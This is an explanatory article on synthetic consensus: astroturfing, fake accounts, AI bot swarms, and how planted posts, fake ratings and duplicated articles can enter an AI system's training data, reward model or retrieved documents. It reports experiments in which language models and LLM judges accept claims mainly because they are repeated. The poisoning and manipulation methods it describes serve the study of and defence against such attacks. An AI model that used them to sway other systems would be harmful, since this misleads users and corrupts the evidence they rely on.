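# How AI systems should weigh apparent public consensus that may be synthetic

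## What is synthetic consensus, and where do AI systems meet it?

Synthetic consensus occurs when one or a few actors make it appear that many independent people agree. It matters for AI systems because they constantly take in public opinion. They learn from forum threads and reviews, they summarise polls and citizens' comments to government agencies, and their developers tune them to people's ratings of their answers.

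Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which chef's knife people recommend. The chatbot reads twelve forum comments and replies that home cooks favour one brand. Seven of the comments praised that brand, but its marketing agency posted five of them, so only two came from home cooks. Brands do plant posts on the forum site Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinion, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

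An outsider can rarely tell which comments come from the company. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh counted brand mentions in 51,129 comments from six Reddit forums about knives. For one brand, 5% of the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Yet those accounts had histories of about four and a half years, spread over 66 forums, much like the accounts in a comparison group. Either a marketing agency or a few enthusiasts could produce that pattern.

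### False claims, fake speakers and inflated support

Astroturfing is the practice of disguising organised messages as spontaneous public opinion, whether people or programs write them. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on "grassroots". The practice is older than language models. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2019), Keller, Schoch and colleagues studied a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service and defined political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting independently. They add that the size and effect of such a campaign are hard to judge without knowing who was behind the accounts. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) distinguishes whether the citizens are authentic from whether the organisation behind them is open about its role. For example, real residents who read out a company's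 script that omits the company's name are authentic citizens with a hidden sponsor.

A fake account, or Sybil account, is one of several identities that a single actor runs in a system that treats each as a separate person. The term "Sybil" goes back to *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's paper on computer networks that have no central owner. Such networks rely on redundancy for protection, for instance by putting the same question to several machines so that one faulty machine does little harm. This protection fails if one machine can pose as many. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources. A chatbot also relies on redundancy when it reads twelve comments instead of one.

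Actors often use fake accounts to build synthetic consensus, but they don't need them. In August 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, issued a rule that bans several ways of creating it. The rule covers invented people, such as AI-generated reviewers and followers supplied by bots. It also bars businesses from paying customers on condition that they write something positive, and bars managers from praising their company's products without disclosing their jobs. A business also may not suppress bad reviews and then present the rest as all or most of what customers wrote, because this can create a synthetic consensus even when every remaining review is honest and comes from a real customer.

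False claims, fake speakers and inflated support for true claims are separate problems that people often confuse, and a check that catches one can miss the others. An honest person can make a false claim, such as a cook who writes that carbon steel never rusts, and a fact-checker can catch the error. A fake speaker is an identity that belongs to no real person, though what it publishes may be accurate. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used sham journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. Fact-checking an article of that kind would not reveal that its author does not exist.

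Inflated support is harder to object to, because the claim itself can be sound. In August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. About 200 of them posted against AI data centres, amplifying legitimate concerns of American citizens, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had already described a covert campaign from China against data-centre construction in the United States. The operators falsified the number of people objecting, but real residents did object to the buildings. A fact-checker might find nothing to correct in the posts, and a moderator who removed the whole topic would silence the residents as well.

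### Three ways in

Public opinion enters an AI system through the text it learns from, the ratings that shape its answers, and the documents it reads while answering.

AI systems first meet synthetic consensus in their training text. Developers collect a vast amount of writing, much of it copied from the public web by programs called crawlers, then filter out junk and remove near-identical copies. The model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in the remaining text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the text that actually followed more likely. A statement that appears in five hundred differently worded posts can push the parameters in much the same direction five hundred times. The finished model has no record of who wrote what, so it can't reliably check whether those posts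 came from five hundred people or one. User-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can post or edit, is valuable for training. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its data, according to Fast Company Middle East, which cites Reuters. Data poisoning means placing material in training data, or in documents that a model will retrieve, to change what the model says.

Ratings enter afterwards. A model fresh from reading the web continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, and developers commonly improve it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers:

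1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user clicking a button, picks the better one.
3. After many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score.
4. The first model practises on new questions, and the training procedure reinforces answers that the reward model scores highly.

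Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on raters' choices. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so equal scores mean an even chance. Suppose 100 honest raters split evenly between A and B, and one actor adds 50 ratings for A from fake accounts. A then has 100 of 150 votes, or two-thirds, and the best-fitting scores put A ahead by about 0.69. A real reward model fits many comparisons at once, so one pair would not determine its scores this exactly. The system would still begin to favour answers like A, even though no honest rater had changed their mind.

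Documents enter last, when the system answers a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the user's question into a search, ranks the matching pages or passages, and gives the model the top few along with the question. The model then writes its reply from them. This is what happened to the shopper. Five planted comments are a negligible share of the millions on a website, but they are nearly half of what the model reads if it sees only twelve. A deep-research agent repeats this process on a larger scale. It breaks a question into parts, runs many searches, opens pages, decides what to look up next, and writes a report with citations. Reading more pages helps if they have different origins. If one actor wrote several of them, that actor's pages may turn up in many of the searches and be cited as separate sources.

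The routes also differ in speed. Planted training text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and a false rating has none until the next round of tuning. A planted page can change an answer as soon as the search system finds it.

### The argument about AI swarms

Faking a crowd used to take at least an office full of people. Operators saved labour by reusing scripts and posting on schedules, and investigators learned to look for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January 2026, argues that this similarity is disappearing. The paper uses the term "malicious AI swarm" for what results when someone combines language models with multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs plan, remember and pass messages to one another. Such a swarm is a set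 of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to the reactions they get, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

One operator could then set a goal for thousands of personas. Each would have a photorealistic face, keep its own hours and write its own posts in the slang of the community it had joined. The agents could try out many versions of a message, measure the response and spread the ones that worked. No two posts would need to share a sentence. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, three of the article's authors, conclude in their essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that searching for copied text no longer works. The same change makes training data harder to clean, since a filter that removes near-identical copies will tend to keep five hundred paraphrases of one message.

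According to the *Science* article, the main harm is the loss of independence among voices, more than any single falsehood. The article starts from the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the pooled judgement of many people can be more accurate than that of experts. Pooling works because individuals err in different directions and their errors partly cancel. When one operator controls a large part of the crowd, the errors in that part all run in the same direction, so they don't cancel. Citizens who mistake these voices for separate people give their agreement too much weight, and some repeat the shared view, which adds real voices to the false ones.

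This is a policy argument. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and they do not estimate how many swarms exist or how far one could move opinion. In the measured case they cite, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes that result partly to the limits of human labour. That may be right, but it is still conjecture that automation would have done better.

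Later evidence gives more support to the claim that these campaigns are feasible than to the claim that they influence people. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post summarised a *New York Times* investigation into state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms, which had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. US officials told the newspaper that agents had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and got about 1,000 working, that their comments had not been very successful, and that the exercise was defensive research. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence in October of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. DiResta's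 *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) grants that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence the public. In the simulations in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), where the participants were also language models rather than people, adding 80 opposing AI agents raised the share of participants against capitalism by 33.2% and the share against abortion by 12.5%.

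Doubts about whether propaganda persuades people matter less when it is aimed at machines. A Twitter post that hardly anyone sees has failed as propaganda for people, but a crawler may still copy it. The *Science* article cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. Because the sites are awkward to use and draw few human visitors, the article infers that they are meant for the crawlers that collect text for language models.

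### When agreement is evidence, and when it is the answer

How much harm a fake crowd does depends on what an AI system is using the crowd's opinions to find out. If the question is whether a drug works, agreement among patients is at best evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on their opinions, so the system can set aside suspect posts and look for a clinical trial. But when the question is whether people like a film, their opinions are the fact it is trying to establish, and no independent source can replace them.

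For agreement to serve as evidence, the reports must be independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the truth of the matter is fixed. Deception can remove that independence, but honest reports also lack it when they descend from a single observation, text or actor. The idea that synthetic consensus is a greater danger than false content appears in the *Science* article, in UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), in Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* and in the essay by Marcus and colleagues. All four come from the article's authors or from institutions that employ them. Nobody hid these ties, but a system that treated the four as separate endorsements would count one source four times.

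When an AI system wants to know how many people hold a view, rather than whether the view is true, it should count each person once, and the people counted should resemble the population in question. Someone who likes a film because their friends liked it still belongs in the total, whereas someone who believes in a drug because their friends do adds no evidence that it works. Fake people make the total wrong. If 400 of 1,000 viewers liked the film and the studio adds 500 fake fans, approval rises from 40% to 60%, and a film that most viewers didn't like appears to be one that most people enjoy. Fake support for a true claim about a drug would at least leave the system with a correct belief, though held too confidently. Fake support for the film gives it a wrong answer, because the level of support is what it was trying to measure.

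A count of opinions on social media can mislead even when every account is real. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn journalists, election monitors and policymakers against using social media to gauge public sentiment in African countries, where they could mistake synthetic consensus among connected people for national opinion. Only 36% of the population in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. If an AI system summarises posts from such a country, removing the fake accounts would correct one distortion, but the summary would still leave out people who are offline.

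Many questions mix the two uses. The shopper asked what people recommend, which can be answered by counting, but presumably wanted a good knife, and recommendations are only evidence of which knife is good. RLHF mixes them too. A rater's choice between two birthday poems is more or less what the developer wants to know, but a choice between two answers about the dose of a medicine is evidence of which answer is correct. The reward model turns both choices into the same kind of score.

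## How much evidence is agreement worth?

Agreement is evidence for a claim to the extent that people are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If patients would praise a drug just as often whether or not it worked, a thousand endorsements would be no evidence either way.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

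### Independent reports

Suppose each reporter answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, whichever answer is right. One report in favour of a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by p/(1 − p), and n independent reports in favour multiply them by (p/(1 − p))ⁿ. At p = 0.65, the factor for each report is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Someone who starts at even odds therefore reaches about 22 to 1 after five reports, a probability of 96%, and about 238,000 to 1 after twenty. A report against the claim divides the odds by the same factor, so thirteen reports for and seven against change the odds as much as six reports in favour.

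The factor can be much smaller if reporters say yes too readily. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, use one probability for a favourable report when the claim is true and another when it is false, and the ratio of the first to the second replaces p/(1 − p). A reviewer who praises 90% of good knives and 60% of bad ones multiplies the odds that a knife is good by only 1.5. Independent reporters have unrelated errors, but they can still agree most of the time because they are all responding to the same truth.

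The best-known argument for trusting majorities rests on the same condition. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group with an odd number of voters, who are right or wrong independently of one another and who each have the same chance, above one half, of being right. He showed that the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter has a 65% chance of being right, the majority is right 72% of the time in a group of three, 85% in a group of eleven and more than 99% in a group of 101.

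Secret ballots don't guarantee independence of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that two voters who never meet may still have read the same witness statement, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. If one voter is wrong, something they share has probably misled that voter, so the other is more likely to be wrong too.

We could treat the votes as independent only once all these common causes are fixed, but then Condorcet's other condition fails, because people who are usually right are usually wrong when the witness is a convincing liar. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with more defensible premises and a weaker conclusion, which is that large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

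### Reports that share an error

A shared error can make an average much less accurate than it appears. Suppose 100 reviewers measure a laptop's battery life, but the maker sent all of them machines from one unusual batch. This gives their results a shared error with a typical size (standard deviation) of one hour. Each reviewer also makes a separate error, typically two hours. Averaging the 100 results shrinks the separate errors to about 12 minutes but leaves the shared error at one hour. A reader who assumed independence would expect the average to be off by about 13 minutes, when the typical error is about 61 minutes.

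Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. In this example it is the shared part of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, divided by the whole: 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Then k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. The 100 reviews are worth about 4.8. As k grows, the value approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.2 no number of reviews is worth more than five independent ones. If r is 1, the reports are copies, and any number of them is worth one.

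The formula is exact when the errors follow a Gaussian bell curve, have the same typical size and are equally correlated. Survey statisticians have long used it to correct for sampling people in clusters. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied the Gaussian case and found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

Correlations too small to notice in a few reports matter in a large crowd. At r = 0.01, ten reports are still worth about nine independent ones, but a thousand are worth only 91, and no crowd is worth more than 100. A system that reads thousands of posts therefore can't safely assume they are independent, even if it has good reason to think they nearly are.

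For yes-or-no reports, the Gaussian formula is an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculated exact values for a simple model in which a source is right or wrong about the facts and each of its reports may garble what the source said. In the model, a single report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports if the correlation is 0.3, and 1.27 if it is 0.6. The Gaussian formula gives slightly higher values, 1.88 and 1.36. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) found that how many independent experts a dependent group is equivalent to can sometimes be computed exactly and sometimes only bounded.

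The correlation can also come from whoever reads the evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos, then pooled the estimates as if they were independent. With a single reading, the pooled 95% interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because more readings narrowed the interval without reducing the memo's own error. With 16 readings from 16 separate memos, the interval contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

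The model also tended to repeat its mistakes. Its errors in reading one memo had a correlation of about 0.72 across attempts, so by the Gaussian formula, 32 attempts were worth about 1.4 independent readings. Asking the same model again, or running many copies of it, would do little to correct a misreading.

In another of Bara's examples, two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time justify a probability of 84.5% if they are independent and 70% if one copies the other. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the right probability in both cases.

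### A crowd that one actor may have written

In the laptop example each new review adds at least a little information. A planted crowd may add none. Suppose that with probability c one actor wrote all the reports, and would have written them in favour of the claim whether or not it was true. Otherwise the reports are honest and independent, each with accuracy p. The likelihood ratio of n unanimous reports is then

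[c + (1 − c)pⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The top line is the chance of unanimous support if the claim is true. Either the actor produced the support, or the crowd was honest and all n people were right. The bottom line is the same chance if the claim is false, in which case an honest crowd would be unanimous only if all n people were wrong. The table below uses p = 0.65 and c = 0.01, so the reader starts out 99% confident that the crowd is genuine. The last column also assumes that the reader starts with even odds on the claim.

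| Unanimous reports | Likelihood ratio if surely honest | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of fabrication | Chance that one actor wrote them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 5 | 22 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 10 | 488 | 2.3 | 60% |
| 20 | 238,000 | 1.02 | 99% |

The evidence is strongest at five reports and then weakens. Even if the claim is true, twenty honest people who are each right only 65% of the time would be unanimous about once in 5,500 tries. The actor produces unanimity every time, so fabrication becomes by far the best explanation for twenty unanimous reports, even if it seemed unlikely at first. For a more trusting reader, the decline only starts later. With c at one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 30, with seven reports, and falls to 1.2 by twenty.

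Unanimity is more suspicious when the question is harder. If people are right 99% of the time, as they might be about whether a local shop has closed, twenty honest reports would usually be unanimous. With the same 1% suspicion, the likelihood ratio is then about 82. It is much more suspicious if twenty strangers all agree about which of two similar knives stays sharp longer.

In the table, unanimity suggests that the reports may be fabricated, but it doesn't count against the claim. The likelihood ratio falls towards 1 but never below it, so the reader ends up roughly where they began. Agreement counts against a claim only if it suggests faking and faking is more common when the claim is false. That is plausible for product reviews, since the maker of a good product has less need to buy praise. Suppose the probability of fabrication is 0.5% when a product is good and 2% when it is bad. Five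 unanimous positive reviews still favour the product, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.8, but twenty count against it, with a ratio of about 0.26. After reading all twenty, a reader who began at even odds would put the chance that the product is good at about 21%.

A faker can avoid all this by adding some dissent. Suppose each planted report has a 65% chance of favouring the claim, as an honest report would if the claim were true. The planted crowd then looks exactly like an honest crowd that got the answer right. Thirteen reports for and seven against would have a likelihood ratio of 41 if they were certain to be honest, and the ratio is still about 29 with a 1% chance of this kind of fabrication. Thirteen planted supporters and seven planted critics are far more persuasive than twenty planted supporters. As more reports arrive in the same proportions, the ratio keeps rising towards 1/c,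 here 100, rather than falling back.

Only that ceiling still protects the reader, and it depends on how likely fabrication was in the first place. Further reports can't raise it if the same actor could have written them too. A rule of thumb such as "distrust unanimous reviews" works only against fakers who haven't heard of it. It makes matters worse when they have, because a reader who believes that fakers are always unanimous will take the thirteen-to-seven split as proof of honesty and give it the full 41.

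Real cases are messier than this all-or-nothing example because an actor often adds voices to an existing crowd. Of the shopper's twelve comments about knives, five came from a marketing agency and seven from other people. Leaving out everything suspicious would also discard honest testimony.

### The dispute over whether numbers matter

Philosophers have debated the same problem for a layperson choosing between experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether such a person should side with the more numerous camp. He has doubts, and his first example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru has already spoken, hearing from a follower adds nothing, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Similarly, a fourth person who repeats a rumour doesn't make it more credible if all four simply accepted what they heard.

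Goldman puts the point in terms of likelihoods. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and then expert Y turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

If we already know that X believes a claim, the strength of the evidence added by Y's agreement is given by this likelihood ratio: P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false).

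A blind follower always agrees with X, so both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. If Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, but equally often when X is right and when X is wrong, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1, and Y's agreement adds no support. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add support, Y must be less likely to agree when X is mistaken. This could be because Y saw the event separately, ran a separate experiment, or heard X's reasons, looked for flaws that X had missed and found none.

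This ratio is the general form of the rule for independent reports. When X and Y are fully independent, X's belief makes no difference to Y's once the truth is fixed, and the ratio reduces to p/(1 − p). Goldman also concludes that a smaller camp can outweigh a larger one, which holds in the Gaussian model. A thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth just under two independent reporters, while ten people with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about seven. In Goldman's example, creationists would not deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists merely by outnumbering them, because he takes creationists to depend more on their opinion leaders.

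Goldman reports a suggestion from the philosopher John Pollock that, without evidence to the contrary, we should treat experts' opinions as independent of one another, which would let us simply count them. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field so often have influences in common. The effective-number formula supports Goldman's view for large crowds. Pollock's default sets r at exactly zero, the only value at which the evidence from agreement has no ceiling. If r is actually 0.01, a thousand opinions count as only about 91 independent ones.

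In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that choosing between experts by counting how many hold each view is often a bad idea. But Goldman relies on the principle that a non-independent opinion adds nothing, and Coady argues that this is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He thinks the principle's failure matters for rumours as well as experts.

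Opinions that depend on a single source can still add evidence, as when people choose which guru to follow. Suppose half of all gurus are good ones, who are right 90% of the time, half are bad ones, who are right 50% of the time, and an outsider can't tell which kind a particular guru is. If a claim starts at even odds, the guru's word alone raises its probability to 70%. Now suppose that people look into a guru's record before joining, and that a given person joins 60% of the good gurus they examine and 30% of the bad ones. One follower raises the probability of the claim to about 77%, although the follower only repeats what the guru said. Many followers who had each looked into the record separately would raise it towards 90%, but no higher, because even a good guru is wrong 10% of the time.

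Goldman's ratio gives the same answer. When the claim is true, a guru who believes it is more likely to be one of the good ones, and so more likely to have attracted the follower. The ratio is about 1.4. The example therefore doesn't refute his formula, and the objection to him is that a ratio of exactly 1 is rarer than his examples of gurus and rumours suggest. The ratio is above 1 here only because the followers could have chosen not to follow the guru. If a marketing agency opens a thousand accounts to praise its client, none of them reflects such a choice, so for them the ratio is 1.

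Jennifer Lackey also defends counting numbers, arguing that a person who relies on an expert can still watch for reasons to doubt the expert, and that the agreement of someone who does this is some evidence. Alves and Posselt discuss her argument alongside Coady's criticisms in their survey of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Suppose each follower repeats 80% of the expert's true claims and 70% of the false ones, having caught a few of the errors. One follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.14, and the agreement of ten who check separately multiplies them by about 3.8. If all ten would notice and miss the same errors, their agreement is worth only as much as one follower's.

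Lackey is right that such agreement adds support, but Goldman had already allowed for it when he described an expert who looks for flaws in another's reasons. They disagree mainly about how common careful followers are. That is a factual question, and the answer is different for climate scientists than for accounts on a review site.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List 2004) describes jurors who copy nobody, so Goldman's worry about followers doesn't apply to them. Each juror is better than chance at interpreting the evidence. But they all see the same evidence, and it may mislead even an ideal observer, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. An outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty and hears that ten jurors voted to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the ten votes show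 that the evidence was probably misleading. The votes are therefore independent given the evidence, but not given only whether the defendant is guilty.

As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror reads it correctly 65% of the time. Five unanimous votes for guilt then have a likelihood ratio of about 6.4, and twenty have a ratio of almost 9, which is the limit. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the vote, a unanimous vote for guilt by a jury of any size can't raise the probability of guilt above 90%. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires 95%, even ten million jurors would not be enough.

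In this model, additional votes matter only up to a point. The second guilty vote multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and the eleventh by about 1.01, because early votes help establish what the evidence means and later ones can add little to that. The value of agreement levels off here, whereas in the fabrication example it collapsed. Honest jurors misread misleading evidence as often as they misread good evidence, so their unanimity is no sign that the evidence was bad. A faker who writes every report in favour produces unanimity each time, so unanimity can be a sign of fabrication.

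An AI system that has read fifty articles based on one press release still has only one source for the release's claims. A fifty-first article may help it understand the release but can't show that the release is accurate. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and the release comes from a source that is right 90% of the time. The release raises the odds that the claim is true to 9 to 1, and articles that repeat it leave them there. A second source that agreed, was also right 90% of the time and had errors unrelated to those of the first would raise the odds to 81 to 1.

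## How do language models treat repeated and crowd-backed claims?

People often fail to discount agreement that comes from a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave participants several articles that supported the same conclusion. In one version the articles drew on independent primary sources, and in another they all drew on the same one. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

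Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) later found a limit to this effect. In *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, they suggested that the illusion occurs when people are unsure whether the primary sources are independent. When the researchers made the independence clear, participants put more weight on the conclusion with several independent sources. People can distinguish independent agreement from repetition of a single source, but they don't reliably do so unless the difference is pointed out. Researchers have found a similar problem in language models, which may recognise that claims share a source but still not adjust for it.

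### Repeated text and real majorities

A model that sides with the majority could be responding to the number of people who support a claim or to the number of times the claim appears. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the two. The researchers built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products, so that no model could have learned the right answer in training. Each model was given two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two values. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

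They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. They measured the probability that each model gave each option as its next word, and how far that probability moved once the tables had sources. If a model gives one nationality a 50% chance without sources, and 60% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

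Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct, but when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%.

The researchers then set one government table against support from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

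| Support for the users' answer | Average change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |

Two users' separate tables contain the same testimony as one table that names both users, yet the effects differed by almost 28 points. Showing one user's table twice adds no testimony, but it shifted the models' answers nearly as much as adding a second user's table. Whenever a table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the government's answer to the users' answer. When the two users shared one table, the models kept the government's answer. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, and a real second supporter made little difference.

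A model could reasonably prefer a civil registry to two anonymous users, but it has no good reason to change that preference because one user's claim appears twice. The models normally preferred a table with a source to one without, but they mostly preferred the unsourced table when it appeared twice.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, and that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking of sources.

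Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, on examples in which one table appeared twice. The training rewarded the copy for matching the probabilities that the original model gave when each table appeared once. It also penalised changes to answers where nothing was repeated, so that the copy would keep its preferences between sources. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

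With a prompt about credibility added, the trained copy was much less sensitive to repetition. In contests between a government agency and an unsourced claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In contests between a government agency and a social media user, it fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These results come from one small model, and the repeated tables were identical. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a program that deletes duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. Such a program would not catch posts that make the same claim in different words.

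### Copies shown to a judge

Some AI systems use a language model as a judge, for instance to decide which claims from the news another model should learn. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether such judges treat reprints as confirmation. The researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented each one in news reports from invented outlets. Four models had to answer "True" or "False". The short answers left little room for reasoning. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a separate reasoning step, which users cannot turn off, so the researchers limited it to the minimum. The table gives the share of false claims that each judge accepted.

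| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Accepting one of these claims was not in itself an error, because the people were invented and the reports were almost the only evidence. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The relevant measure is how much acceptance rose between one report and three identical ones, since the two reprints add no evidence. The rise was very large for Llama 3.2 and phi4. For the two Gemini models it was small enough to be due to chance, although Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, so its rate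 had little room to rise.

The effect persisted when phi4 could answer "Unsure" as well as "True" or "False". It answered "Unsure" for about two-thirds of the claims after one report, but "True" for 96% of them after three identical reports.

Outlet names mattered as well as repetition. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An actor posting under several names would therefore have influenced these two judges more than one posting the same text repeatedly under one name. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three copies from different outlets. The experiment did not establish why acceptance fell. Sensible suspicion of too much agreement is one possible explanation, but for Llama 3.2, lengthening the prompt with unrelated reports had a similar effect.

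Gemini 2.5 Pro was more discriminating, accepting differently worded reports more often than identical ones. This is reasonable if different wording suggests separate reporting, but one actor can easily have a language model write three versions of a story. With a note that the three versions were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. The other three judges' acceptance did not fall significantly.

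The note that all the reports were reprints of one story had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, and too much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's acceptance was about 64% after one report, and the note should only have returned it to that level. Instead, Gemini accepted none of the claims and also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it took the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

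The forced choice partly explains that result. When "Unsure" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim that carried the note. That is a defensible reply to a single unverified report, unlike "False". But a system that only accepts or rejects claims would still have discarded the true ones, which matters because much honest news reaches readers as reprints of one agency's story.

Repetition also has less effect when a claim contradicts what a model already knows. For false claims that contradicted familiar facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. Planted agreement is therefore likely to have the most effect on subjects a model knows little about, such as new products, local businesses and private individuals.

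### Noticing a common source and allowing for it

Some more recent models are much less sensitive to plain repetition. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which observers made conflicting reports, sometimes through messengers who only passed on what an observer had recorded. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7. When the second speaker instead passed on a separate observation, the choices changed by 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

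This is close to the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues found, and differences between the models may not be the only reason. In these scenarios, the models could trace each message to an observation, which is seldom possible with web pages. The results also depended on how the researchers arranged the evidence. In another set of scenarios, which varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence together, independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7.

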